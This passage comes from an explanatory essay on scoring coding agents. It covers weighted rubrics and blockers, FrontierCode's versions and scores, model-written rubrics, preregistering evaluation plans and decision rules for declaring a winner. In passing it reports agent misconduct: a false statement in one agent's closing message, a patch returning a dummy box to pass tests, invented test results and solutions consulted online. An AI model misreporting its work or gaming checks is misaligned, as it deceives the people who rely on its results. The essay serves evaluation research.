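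The weights can decide it too. Both systems meet the first criterion, so its weight can't affect their order. With the criteria in the table, A leads exactly when

$$w_2 > w_3+w_4+w_5,$$

that is, when the default output matters more than the tests, the README and the duplication combined. The task-setter's weights put 3 on one side and 4 on the other. Someone whose nightly scripts read the output of `tally` would probably choose differently.

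### What a blocker changes

A weighted share lets a system make up for a serious fault with enough minor virtues. A blocker prevents this. If *K* is the set of blockers, the score becomes

$$S_K=\Big(\prod_{k\in K}s_k\Big)\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If the default output is a blocker, B's score falls from 0.7 to 0 and A's stays at 0.6. A very large weight on the default output would also put A ahead, but A's score would then barely reflect its missing tests and documentation. With a weight of 30 instead of 3, for example, A would score 0.89 and B 0.19.

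The two designated tests for `tally` make the first two criteria blockers and give the other three a weight of zero. This is also a fairly extreme judgement about what matters, but people seldom notice it because nobody had to write down the zero weights.

A grading mistake does more damage when the criterion is a blocker, because failing a blocker reduces the whole score to zero. Suppose a grader wrongly fails a faultless patch on each criterion 2% of the time, independently. With no blockers, these mistakes lower the patch's score by 2% on average. With ten blockers, they reduce it to zero about 18% of the time. So a rubric's author has good reason to use few blockers and to reserve them for criteria that can be graded reliably.

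### FrontierCode

In June 2026, Cognition, which makes and sells the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode, a benchmark that scores patches with weights and blockers. Its 150 tasks come from 36 open-source projects (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). More than 20 maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and rubrics, spending over 40 hours on each task. The requests are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. Each request comes with the project's guidelines on tests, style and linting (automatic checks for errors and formatting), and the agent has to infer the rest from the codebase, as a human contributor would.

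The rubrics cover six qualities. Although this is a rubric score, running code or a script settles most of the verdicts.

| Quality | How the grader checks it | Verdict by |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | Hidden tests must pass; on complex tasks a model first adapts them to the patch | Execution |
| Regression safety | A command must finish without an error | Execution |
| Mechanical cleanliness | Build, lint and style commands must finish without an error | Execution |
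| Test correctness | The agent's own tests must fail on the original code | Execution |
| Scope | The patch must stay within limits on files and size; sometimes a model checks where the changes are | Script, sometimes judgement |
| Code quality | A model compares the patch with a written instruction, and its score must reach a threshold | Judgement |

The grader runs the agent's tests on the old code and requires them to fail, because a test that already passes there can't show that the patch fixed anything. This check needs no judge and catches empty tests, but it doesn't catch tests that cover too little. B's three tests would all fail on the old version of `tally`, which has no `--json` option, so B would get full credit even though its tests don't cover the header row.

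Adapting the tests is a remedy for tests that are too narrow. The tool mutagent uses a language model to edit the tests, or the application code, so that details such as function names match the agent's patch, and then the tests run as usual. If the hidden tests import `to_json`, it could replace that name with the name of A's function so that A's patch can pass. The drawback is that the verdict then depends on a model's edit. Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen tests, and some of the loosened tests also accepted wrong patches, so these edits are worth checking by hand.

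Before Cognition accepts a task, the task's author has to write four solutions aimed at scores spread between 0 and 100%. If a mediocre solution scores as well as a good one, something is wrong with the criteria or the weights. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference one, to check whether the rubric is too rigid, and tries to get a bad solution past it. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher then review the task, usually more than once. The four solutions show that the rubric reproduces its author's ordering, but not that another maintainer of the same project would order them the same way. This matters because METR's maintainers often rejected patches that their projects had already merged.

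Lu and colleagues say that any patch that satisfies the criteria would be approved. The natural way to test this is to use METR's method of giving maintainers the patches without the scores and comparing their decisions with the rubric's results. The launch post reports no such comparison. It reports an 81% reduction in errors, but describes it once as a lower rate of false accepts than SWE-Bench Pro and once as fewer misclassifications of any kind than "other leading benchmarks". These are different claims, so I put little weight on the number.

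### FrontierCode's scores, then and now

The benchmark reports a pass rate, which is the share of runs that clear every blocker, and a score, which is the average of $S_K$ over all runs. The score therefore equals the pass rate multiplied by the average weighted share among the runs that pass. A score of 45% could come from a system that passes half the time with nearly complete work (0.5 × 0.9) or from one that passes 60% of the time with less complete work (0.6 × 0.75). A buyer who plans to repair the patches might prefer the second system.

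Each model attempts every task five times at each of its reasoning-effort settings, and the leaderboard shows its average score at the best setting. Taking the best of several noisy averages inflates every model's score a little, and slightly more for models with more settings. Each entry also pairs a model with a coding harness. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of the benchmark's second version, lists Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Devin among the harnesses.

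At launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on Main, the subset of the 100 hardest tasks, and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on those 50. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on Main in version 1.1. That version gives zero to runs that used the internet unfairly, for instance by consulting a source that contains the solution.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, introduced a harder version of the benchmark. Its tasks come from 55% more repositories and include 43% more blockers, and the reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. It also compared eight models on both versions.

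| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

Every score fell, although no model got worse. Adding blockers lowers scores almost automatically. If a system clears all the blockers in 60% of its runs, and a new edition has 43% more blockers that are equally hard and independent, the pass rate drops to about 48%. The tasks changed at the same time, so we can't tell from the table how much of the fall the blockers caused. But because scores can shift this much between editions, a FrontierCode score means little without its version number.

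Cognition has a stake in these rankings because SWE-2 is its own model. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the model's 50.0% as within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 at a much lower cost. Seven weeks later, the company published a table in which SWE-2 fell from third to sixth, which is some evidence that it didn't design the new version to favor its own model. The fall also doesn't show that Cognition had fitted SWE-2 to the old tasks, because Kimi K3, the model Cognition trained it from, fell by about as much. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one.

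A less obvious conflict of interest remains. Cognition trains SWE-2 and its researchers approve every rubric, so their idea of good code could influence both the model and the rubrics. Outsiders can't easily check for this because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models don't train on them, though it does let other model developers run the evaluation.

### Rubrics written by a model

Most evaluators can't get forty hours of a maintainer's time for each task. Raghavendra and colleagues at Scale AI had a model write the rubrics instead, for about 25 cents each. Their method has two stages.

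In the first stage, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets the issue and the codebase from before the human fix. It can search the code, read files and run commands, but it can't see the hidden tests, the reference patch or the project's later history. It then writes a list of criteria, each weighted 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have). In the second stage, a judge, GPT-5, reads the issue, the rubric and the patch and marks each criterion as met or unmet. The judge runs no code and doesn't see the record of the run. The score is the share of the total weight that belongs to met criteria, and no criterion is a blocker.

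The agent has to write four kinds of criteria:

- **File change** (4 to 8 criteria): the edits are small, in the right place and sufficient. For `tally`, a criterion might limit the patch to the code for options and printing.
- **Spec alignment** (3 to 6): the patch does what the issue asks, such as printing the counts as JSON.
- **Integrity** (3 to 6): the patch doesn't cheat or make a mess, for example by weakening existing tests or renaming things throughout the codebase.
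- **Runtime** (3 to 6): the code should behave as intended when it runs, as far as a reader can tell. A careful reader of B's patch could find the header row this way.

To test the rubrics, Raghavendra and colleagues had two small open-weight models attempt each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified 16 times. For each task, they picked the patch with the highest rubric score and checked whether it passed the benchmark's tests. They did the same with several other selection methods. The figures are the percentage of tasks resolved.

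| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Most similar to the other 15 patches | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Similarity to a patch written by an agent | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| A model's direct estimate that the patch is correct | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| **Rubric written by an agent** | **40.6** | **54.2** |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

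The rubrics closed about 60% of the gap between a random choice and a perfect one, and beat the best rival by 3.5 and 4.0 points. That lead is modest, since each rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, but it is somewhat more reliable than those errors suggest because the experiment compared every method on the same patches. More surprisingly, reading the code against a rubric worked better than running model-written tests. The experiment doesn't compare rubrics with good human tests, because human tests determine which choices count as right.

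For the same reason, the experiment shows that the rubrics predict test results but can't show that the rubrics are more accurate than tests. It also has the faults of the benchmark it is based on, which OpenAI stopped using a month later.

A patch can score high in this system without being nearly ready. With 20 criteria of average weight 2, failing one must-have criterion removes only 7.5% of the score. Patches that failed the benchmark's tests often still scored around 0.4 to 0.5. This does little harm when the score is used to choose the best of 16 attempts, since only their order matters. Anyone using the score to decide whether to merge a patch would need to add blockers.

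The quality of the model writing the rubrics makes a large difference. When Qwen3-32B wrote the rubrics for Qwen3-Coder's patches, the chosen patches resolved about 43% of tasks, only slightly above the 39.6% from choosing at random. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rubrics did 4.0 points worse on one model's patches and 1.4 points worse on the other's when it wrote them without exploring the codebase.

### Writing a good criterion

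A criterion should concern one property. If it says "The option works and has tests", the judge must decide how to grade A, whose option works but has no tests. Raghavendra and colleagues told their agent to keep criteria atomic and self-contained, then had the judge grade a sample of 100 criteria five times each. The verdict varied on 2 of the criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on 9 of 100 written by Qwen3-32B. They credit the instructions for the low figures. Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong, but verdicts that change each time the same criterion is graded are of little use to an evaluator.

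Splitting a criterion into parts can accidentally increase its total weight. If the task-setter for `tally` splits the 3-point criterion "`--json` works" into "the program accepts the option", "the output is valid JSON" and "the counts are right", and gives each part 3 points, the option is then worth 9 points. A patch without the option fails all three parts and loses 9 points for a single fault. Dividing the original 3 points among the parts avoids this.

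A criterion should also have a yes-or-no answer. Two reviewers who agree about a patch may still rate its readability 3 and 4 out of 5, and that difference affects the score. In FrontierCode, a model scores each judged criterion, and a threshold converts that score to a pass or a fail. A yes-or-no criterion needs a clear boundary. "At least one added test fails on the old code" has one, unlike "adds good tests", but it measures something narrower than good testing.

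The hardest requirement is that a criterion accept any valid solution. A more specific criterion is easier to check but more likely to misjudge an unfamiliar solution. For one task in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, a model that hadn't seen the codebase wrote that the fix should target the code that handles relational operators and leave unrelated operators alone. The agent that had explored the codebase instead required a `visit_Compare` method in a particular class. A judge can check the second criterion in seconds, while the first takes some interpretation. But a correct fix that puts the logic elsewhere fails the second, for much the same reason that correct patches failed the `get_annotation` test in pylint.

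There are signs that this happened often. The human patches that had fixed these issues averaged only 0.82 on Claude Sonnet 4.5's rubrics. The file-change criteria were a recurring problem because they could be stricter than the real fix about where to edit. Raghavendra and colleagues also used GPT-5 to classify the criteria failed by patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. In a sample of 100 tasks, it classed 54% of these criteria as useful and 46% as over-specified, redundant or otherwise poor. GPT-5 had also been the judge, so this is not an independent check.

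A rubric can catch problems that tests miss. In one task, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when saving certain figures because some code received no renderer, the object that draws the figure. A patch by Qwen3-32B avoided the crash by returning a dummy box of zero size. It passed every test but scored low on the rubric.

The best way to avoid over-specified criteria is to describe the required result and leave the method open. For example, "the output parses as JSON and contains the count for every file" is better than "adds a `to_json` function", which rejects correct solutions that use a different design. Writing a second, different solution, as FrontierCode does, is a good way to find over-specified criteria, and it is practical for an evaluator with ten tasks.

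FrontierCode 2.0 also includes what Cognition calls thoroughness criteria. These cover things the request doesn't mention but an agent should be able to infer, such as fixing a bug in a second place when the request describes it in only one. People expect this of a good colleague working in a real codebase. But these criteria are close to wide tests. They differ only in that a competent developer could have worked out the requirement from the request and the code, and people will disagree about whether that is true in particular cases.

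### The objection from taste

Critics of rubrics can point to one of FrontierCode's own examples. The task, from the C++ project jsonschema, is to create a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints warnings to standard error (the channel programs use for messages about problems), and to use it for every warning in the codebase. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly to standard error. The user sees the same text either way, but one of the blockers requires the whole message to go through `LOG_WARNING`, so the patch scores zero.

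Lu and colleagues defend the criterion on maintenance grounds. If someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first line of each warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. This is a real fault that no test of present behaviour could find. The request also said to use the function for every warning, which arguably includes all of a warning's lines. The blocker is harder to defend than the criterion. Many maintainers would ask for a two-minute correction or make it themselves, but a zero gives this patch the same score as one that doesn't compile.

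Lu and colleagues concede that rubric design is "inherently subjective". Someone has to choose the criteria, set the weights and decide what blocks a merge, and a different maintainer would choose differently. The usual reply is that tests involve the same choices without stating them, while a rubric writes them down so people can dispute them. I think this is right, but writing the choices down only helps readers who can see the verdicts.

 

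Anyone with the five verdicts on `tally` can redo the ranking with their own weights and see that A leads only if the default output outweighs everything B did better. To add a criterion that the author left out, such as the size of the change, they would have to grade both patches again. They can't do either for FrontierCode, because its tasks and rubrics are private. Cognition could partly fix this by publishing each system's results separately for the six qualities. A buyer who cares more about regressions than style could then reweight the results without seeing the tasks.

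## Fixing the criteria before testing

The task-setter for `tally` wrote the fifth criterion, which decided the ranking, only after seeing A and B tie. Someone who already knows the scores can choose the winner by choosing the criterion, and a reader who sees only the finished rubric can't tell whether that happened.

### The argument

The case for settling the criteria first runs as follows:

1. Almost any comparison has many defensible sets of criteria.
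2. Different sets rank the systems differently.
3. An evaluator who has seen results can favour one set over another, even without meaning to.
4. Trying another set costs very little.
5. So the evaluator should choose the criteria before seeing any results.

Few people would dispute that many criteria are defensible. Whether the choice changes the ranking is a factual question, and Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *UserSWE*, provide a good example. In their benchmark, a simulated user reports a bug and keeps replying until the agent has fixed it or run out of turns. Eleven agents attempted 72 tasks. Three of them scored as follows:

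| Agent | Fixed in 1 turn | Fixed within 4 turns | Fixed within 8 turns | Score discounted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | **31.9%** | 66.7% | 76.4% | 0.593 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | **76.4%** | 80.6% | **0.640** |
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5% | 70.8% | **81.9%** | 0.561 |

Each of the three ranks first among the eleven agents on at least one measure. A developer who wants to hand over a bug and walk away could reasonably judge agents by one-turn fixes, while one who doesn't mind a long conversation might prefer the eight-turn figure. Some of the changes in ranking are probably noise, since only 5 of the 55 pairs of agents differed reliably in whether they eventually fixed the bug. But noise makes the freedom to choose criteria a bigger problem, because a small change to them can reorder agents whose scores are close.

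An evaluator can bias a comparison even by running only one analysis. Suppose agent B scores lower than expected. The evaluator rereads B's failures, finds a test that unfairly rejects a correct patch, and deletes it. The deletion is right, but it gives B an advantage because nobody reread agent A's failures with the same care. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this kind of problem the garden of forking paths. The evaluator made only one set of choices, but would have chosen differently if the data had been different.

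*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) gives an example from its own ranking of eight models by how consistently they infer the structure of a prompt. Some prompts had more than one set of measurements, from campaigns with different budgets. Switching between two defensible rules for handling the repeats changed the rank of three models.

The cost of trying another variant of a coding-agent evaluation depends on what changes. Running the agents again can be expensive: in UserSWE, Claude Fable 5.1 cost about 710 yuan per task, or roughly 51,000 yuan for all 72. Regrading stored patches, as Aggarwal and Hu did, is much cheaper, and changing a rubric's weights takes seconds. The criteria therefore need to be fixed before testing even when the runs are too expensive to repeat.

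Suppose agents A and B are equally good, and any one scoring rule has a 5% chance of showing a clear lead for one of them. With ten independent rules, the chance that at least one shows a clear lead is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Rules applied to the same runs aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

### The choices a benchmark leaves open

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) makes this argument for behavioural experiments, in which researchers give language models the kinds of tasks psychologists give people. It proposes registration (often called preregistration), which means publicly committing to the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. The paper lists 31 choices that a researcher could adjust after seeing results, including the model version, the prompt wording, the tools, the number of samples, the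 treatment of refusals and the statistical test.

To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. The simulation covered all 2,430 combinations of nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. The anchoring index ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1, compared with a typical range of 0.3 to 0.6 in people. A researcher could therefore report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring by choosing different combinations.

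The number 2,430 makes the simulation look more damning than it is, because only the outlier rule is purely a choice of analysis. Anchoring may really vary by model and by question, and a paper that reported all nine models would show that. Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and doesn't claim to settle whether language models anchor. The simulation does show that a finding "across three models" means little if the researcher tested nine and chose which three to report.

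Vaccaro also says that ordinary machine-learning benchmarks leave less freedom because the test set and the metric are standard. This is true of the tasks and tests in SWE-bench, but a comparison of coding systems involves many other choices, including the harness. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) scored nine models in both Claude Code and OpenHands on 129 tasks reconstructed from real users' sessions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from eighth in Claude Code to third in OpenHands, while LongCat-2.0 fell from fourth to eighth.

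| Choice left open | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Harness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rank, from eighth to third of nine |
| How the user writes | A consistently clear and accurate user raised GPT-6-Astra's discounted score in UserSWE by 0.076 and lowered Kimi-K3's by 0.042 |
| Budget | The leader in UserSWE, which depends on the number of turns allowed |
| Retries | In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, one system's score, from 34.4% on a first attempt to 52.9% for at least one success in five |
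| Judge | In UserSWE, GPT-5.6-Sol rewrote 62.4% of the turns it reviewed and Claude Opus 5 rewrote 25.4% |
| Exclusions | Most of OpenCode's deficit with one model in Liu and Han's study, which disappears without the runs that hit the output cap |

In UserSWE, the judge consists of two models from different developers. One drafts a verdict and the user's next message, and the other can rewrite the draft before it takes effect. The models swap roles between tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol may have rewritten more because it was stricter or because Claude Opus 5's drafts were worse. An evaluator who tried both ways of assigning the roles and kept the one whose ranking they preferred would have influenced the results in a way readers couldn't see.

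### What to freeze

Vaccaro's template for a registration asks for exact model versions, verbatim prompts, a main outcome, rules for exclusions and a history of earlier trials. For a comparison of coding systems, the plan should settle at least these points:

- Which model and harness versions will run, with what settings, prompts, tools, network access and limits on time and tokens.
- Which tasks they will attempt, from which snapshot of the code and in which container image, and how many runs each task gets.
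- What the criteria say, what each one weighs, which ones are blockers and how the verdicts combine into a score.
- Who or what judges, with the full instructions and the rule for settling disagreements between repeated verdicts.
- What happens to a run that crashes, times out, hits a rate limit or ends in a refusal.
- Which single result decides the comparison, and what the evaluator will conclude if neither system clearly wins.
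- What the evaluator has already tried, including prompts and rubrics that didn't make the final plan.

The container image should have an exact identifier because a label such as `latest` can later point to a different image. In August 2026, the maintainers of SWE-bench replaced the images labelled `latest` for all 200 tasks in one study described below. Hosted models are harder to identify exactly, since a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. Alternating A's and B's runs over the same few days at least exposes both systems to similar conditions.

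Rules for crashes are easy to forget, and people usually notice they need one only after a crash. If B crashes on a task and the evaluator reruns it until it finishes, B has had more chances than A. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which one part failed four times. Before the fifth attempt, the researchers wrote down that they would treat that part as missing if it failed again. It did, and they reported it as missing instead of estimating a value.

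An evaluator can cheat by trying many setups and registering only one that favours their preferred system. Reporting the earlier trials would expose this, though a dishonest evaluator can leave them out. An honest evaluator who reports trying fifteen prompts still helps readers, because the registered prompt may have won through luck.

### Proving when the plan was written

A common way to date a plan is to publish its hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file, even one character, produces a different fingerprint. An evaluator can publish the hash in advance and keep the file private until the runs are over. Anyone can then recompute it and confirm that the file is the original. (Whether to publish the rubric itself in advance is a separate question, since developers might tune their agents to it.)

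The date on an evaluation plan has to come from someone other than the evaluator. Many researchers store their plan in Git, a version-control system, but Git takes each version's date from the author's own computer. *Layered Mutability* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own plan, which its author fixed in a private repository two days before the run, and asks readers to treat the registration as self-asserted. A public registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) provides an independent date.

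Software can also enforce the plan. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, the command that starts an experiment won't run unless the protocol file exactly matches the committed version. This mainly guards against small changes by honest researchers, since a dishonest one could edit the command too. The study also keeps an append-only log of deviations.

A log of this kind is useful even when it reveals a weakness in the study. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether reminding a small coding agent of its last finding helped it solve tasks, and found no measurable difference. Its log shows that the researchers settled the final form of the main analysis five minutes before they committed the first results. That gap is too short to reassure a sceptic, but without the log, nobody outside the project would have known about it.

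None of these methods proves that the evaluator hadn't already run the comparison privately. Evaluators can partly solve this by registering the plan before a model's release and testing the model afterwards, because only the developer could have seen the model's results before its release.

Vaccaro first takes up an objection from Horton and colleagues (2023), who doubt the value of registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone who distrusts the result can run it again. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easier to try many versions without reporting them, and that rerunning the published version doesn't show what the researcher discarded. The reply is convincing for coding agents, particularly since few readers will spend 51,000 yuan to check one row of a table.

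Vaccaro argues that registration works, citing studies in which registered experiments report smaller effects and more null results than unregistered ones. Less selective reporting could explain this pattern, but so could a tendency to register riskier hypotheses. People who register comparisons of coding agents do publish disappointing results, which is somewhat encouraging.

### A rule for declaring a winner

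A decision rule defines in advance what result would count as a win. Suppose agents A and B each attempt the same 100 tasks once. Both solve the same 50 tasks and fail the same 27. Of the rest, A alone solves 15 and B alone solves 8. A's resolve rate is 65% and B's is 58%, so A leads by 7 percentage points.

Only the 23 tasks on which they differ carry information about which is better. Let *b* be the number that A alone solves, *c* the number that B alone solves, and *N* the number of tasks. The lead and its standard error are

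$$d=\frac{b-c}{N}=\frac{15-8}{100}=0.07,$$

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}=\frac{\sqrt{23-0.49}}{100}\approx 0.047.$$

The 95% interval is the lead plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is 7 points plus or minus about 9, or roughly −2 to +16. If the registered rule is "declare a winner only if the interval excludes zero", the evaluator declares no winner. An exact test gives the same result, since 23 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 8 about 21% of the time. To be declared the winner, A would have needed to win at least 17 of the 23 differing tasks.

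Comparing the systems task by task narrows the interval. If the evaluator instead treated the two resolve rates as coming from separate sets of tasks, the margin would be about 13 points.

A and B may still differ in quality when the result is "no winner". The interval allows for a 16-point lead for A, which would matter a great deal to a buyer. The plan should therefore also include a next step for this result, such as choosing the cheaper system.

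If the proportions stayed the same, about 180 tasks would be enough to make A's lead clear. But an evaluator who adds tasks in batches and stops as soon as the interval excludes zero will declare false winners much more than 5% of the time. *One Run Is Not Enough* shows a better way to extend a study. After seeing the result on 48 pairs of runs, the researchers registered 50 more tasks as a separate test with its own analysis, before any of the new data existed.

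A decision rule also commits the evaluator to reporting an uninteresting result. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) registered the prediction that one way of preparing context for an agent would beat another, and promised to report a tie if that was the result. On 71 tasks that required changes to several files, the test gave a p-value of 0.754, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about three times in four. When the researchers later repeated one condition, 6 of 70 outcomes flipped. At that rate, two runs of the same system would disagree on eight or nine of 100 tasks, so a fair part of the 23 disagreements between A and B could be run-to-run noise.

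### A sealed study from start to finish

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, followed a registered plan closely enough to show its benefits and drawbacks. They asked whether the verdicts of coding tests depend on the environment they run in. Before collecting the main data, they sealed the protocol, code, inputs and predictions by uploading them to a version-controlled repository, and their software would not start if the sealed files had changed.

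Their first study concerned an option in the original version of SWE-Bench Pro that cuts off the network during grading. This keeps tests from depending on outside servers, but it could also reject a correct patch that needs a software package the container lacks. The hypothesis was that the option would reverse at least 3% of accepted verdicts. The researchers estimated a probability of about 85% that the data would not support it. They lowered this to 65% before the main run, after a trial on separate tasks exposed a possible problem with memory limits.

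The plan included a decision rule that the researchers call a gate. To support the hypothesis, the data had to show a loss rate of at least 3%, with a lower confidence bound above 1% and losses on at least five tasks. The study also needed at least 200 usable patches from at least two models. If a complete, valid study fell short of the thresholds, the hypothesis failed, an outcome labeled KILL in the protocol. If a validity check failed, the study was inconclusive.

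The researchers replayed patches on 120 tasks in nearly 6,000 container runs. None of the 281 usable patches lost its verdict, so the result was a KILL. That result is weaker than it sounds. In the researchers' own simulation, the gate detected a true loss rate of 3% less than half the time. Also, only 59 patches, all in Go, were tested in a different configuration with the network off. The other 222 ran under identical conditions in both arms and couldn't have revealed a loss. Zero losses among 59 patches is still compatible with a true rate of almost 5%. Ding and colleagues state that the KILL gives no assurance of safety.

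The earlier trial tested a different offline setup, which supplies only the packages that the human solution needs. This setup rejected 6 of 15 accepted patches. Because the researchers had deliberately chosen tasks likely to cause trouble, they report the six cases as proof that the problem exists and make no claim about how common it is.

An extension to 63 more Go tasks ended inconclusively after more than 3,200 runs because of a strict registered rule. The researchers predicted no rejections and required the human reference patch to pass every baseline run. On one task, it failed one run in three because of an intermittent crash, which also caused the only two rejections of agents' patches. The rule didn't allow the researchers to drop the task or repeat the run, though most readers would probably have accepted either. The researchers advise future evaluators to decide beforehand how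 to handle intermittent crashes, for example by running the reference patch several times and excluding unstable tasks before the comparison starts.

Their second study used the records of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly modifies its own coding agent and tests the new versions on SWE-bench Verified. Ding and colleagues reran 1,929 recorded evaluations, each three times with ample computing power and three times with very little, to see whether unstable tests could have changed which agent version came out best or how three variants of the system ranked. Only two evaluations gave unstable results, and neither decision changed, so this hypothesis also ended in a KILL. However, the best version had beaten the runner-up by 100 tasks to 87, a margin the researchers knew in advance, and the study doesn't show whether unstable tests could change the outcome of a closer contest.

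Further checks, labeled exploratory, produced more disagreement. With newly built container images, the majority verdict over three runs changed in 16 of the 1,929 evaluations (0.83%). Eight of those were for Astropy, an astronomy library, and went from failing every run to passing every run. The ranking again did not change. However, a shift of about one task in 100 could reverse a 1-point lead, though not a 20-point one, without any change in either agent.

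The plan also changed during the study. Five dated amendments came before the data they affected, and four later ones corrected the reporting without changing any run or rule. The researchers disclose that they revised the scripts for two exploratory analyses after sealing the originals. Readers can therefore see which conclusions followed the original plan and discount the others as needed.

### Criteria that emerge during grading

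The main objection to fixing criteria in advance is that people often don't know what they want until they see the work. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched people use a tool for writing checks on a language model's output. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also needed to grade outputs to work out their criteria.

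Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes criteria drift and saw two forms of it. Participants added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model tended to do. Adding a criterion can reflect an improvement in the evaluator's understanding, but reinterpreting one is more worrying in a comparison, because the grader may adjust the standard to fit whichever system they see first.

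The `tally` rubric has a gap of this kind, since no criterion covers the false statement in B's closing message. A task-setter who had never seen an agent make a false statement might well not think to include such a criterion. The task-setter should learn from B's message, but if they add a criterion about honesty and apply it to this comparison, B loses points under one written in response to its own message.

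The usual solution is to let the criteria change during a pilot and then freeze them. Shi and colleagues did this for Trace2Eval, starting with 11 qualities, each scored 0, 1 or 2, and expert weights of 50% for accuracy, 35% for code quality and 15% for user experience. Two people scored the same pilot work independently, compared their reasons, revised the descriptions of the scores and tried again until they agreed well enough. A third person then set a reference score for each item. From then on, the researchers kept the qualities, weights and reference scores fixed and revised only the judge model's instructions, which they froze before scoring the benchmark.

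A pilot can have its own registration. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) used a plan registered in two parts. Part A, registered before the pilot, fixed the data, the candidate settings and the rule for choosing among them. Part B, registered after the pilot but before the main data, fixed the settings the rule had selected. OSF dated them 1 and 5 October 2026. This allows the evaluator to learn from the pilot while limiting what the pilot can change. For coding agents, the pilot should use different tasks from the main comparison, and preferably different systems as well, or the criteria may already favour one of the agents being compared.

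Wu and colleagues audit UserSWE runs with a more open-ended rubric. After each batch, they spend about one person-day reading the records and adding rules for any new kind of failure. The rubric now has 13 items, including invented test results, solutions copied from the web and a catch-all for anything else unusual. The auditors mark a score as untrustworthy only if the flagged behaviour changed the final verdict.

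This works because the audit mostly checks whether a score is valid and doesn't change the definition of success. It still risks treating agents unevenly, since those in later batches face more rules than those in earlier ones. An evaluator who copies the method should also apply each new rule to the old records. When a new criterion concerns quality, such as honesty in the closing message, the fairest course is to keep the registered score, report a second score that includes the new criterion, and add the criterion to the next edition.

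### A frozen rubric can still be a bad one

Freezing a rubric prevents the evaluator from adjusting it to fit the results, but it doesn't improve what the rubric measures. If the `tally` task-setter had registered all five criteria and their weights a month earlier, B would still have won with a patch that breaks other people's scripts.

A careful pilot doesn't guarantee that graders will agree, either. Shi and colleagues measured agreement on 56 pieces of work with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The weighted average was 0.34 between the two people and 0.17 between the judge model and the reference scores. On readability, the judge's agreement with the reference was slightly worse than chance. The researchers emphasise that the judge matched the reference 93% of the time on whether work scored above zero,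 about as often as the people did. But that is much easier to judge than the finer distinctions most rankings depend on. Kappa can also be low when nearly all the work deserves the same grade, so 0.17 may understate the judge's reliability.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, had a similar experience with a registered rubric for recording how well published evaluations disclose that a model may have seen the answers. They froze the coding instructions and gave them to two people from outside the team. On the 29 documents in the main analysis, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 depending on the question, with a median of 0.21. When one person coded the same material twice, agreement reached 0.84. So each coder probably interpreted the instructions fairly consistently, but differently from the other. They disagreed mostly about when a question applied to a document,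 and less about what the document said.

Before the rubric is frozen, two people who didn't write it can separately grade a few pilot patches. If they disagree about whether "no duplicated printing code" applies to a copied loop with three changed lines, the criterion needs rewriting before the rubric is registered and the main comparison begins.

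## Criteria that can be checked against the record of a run

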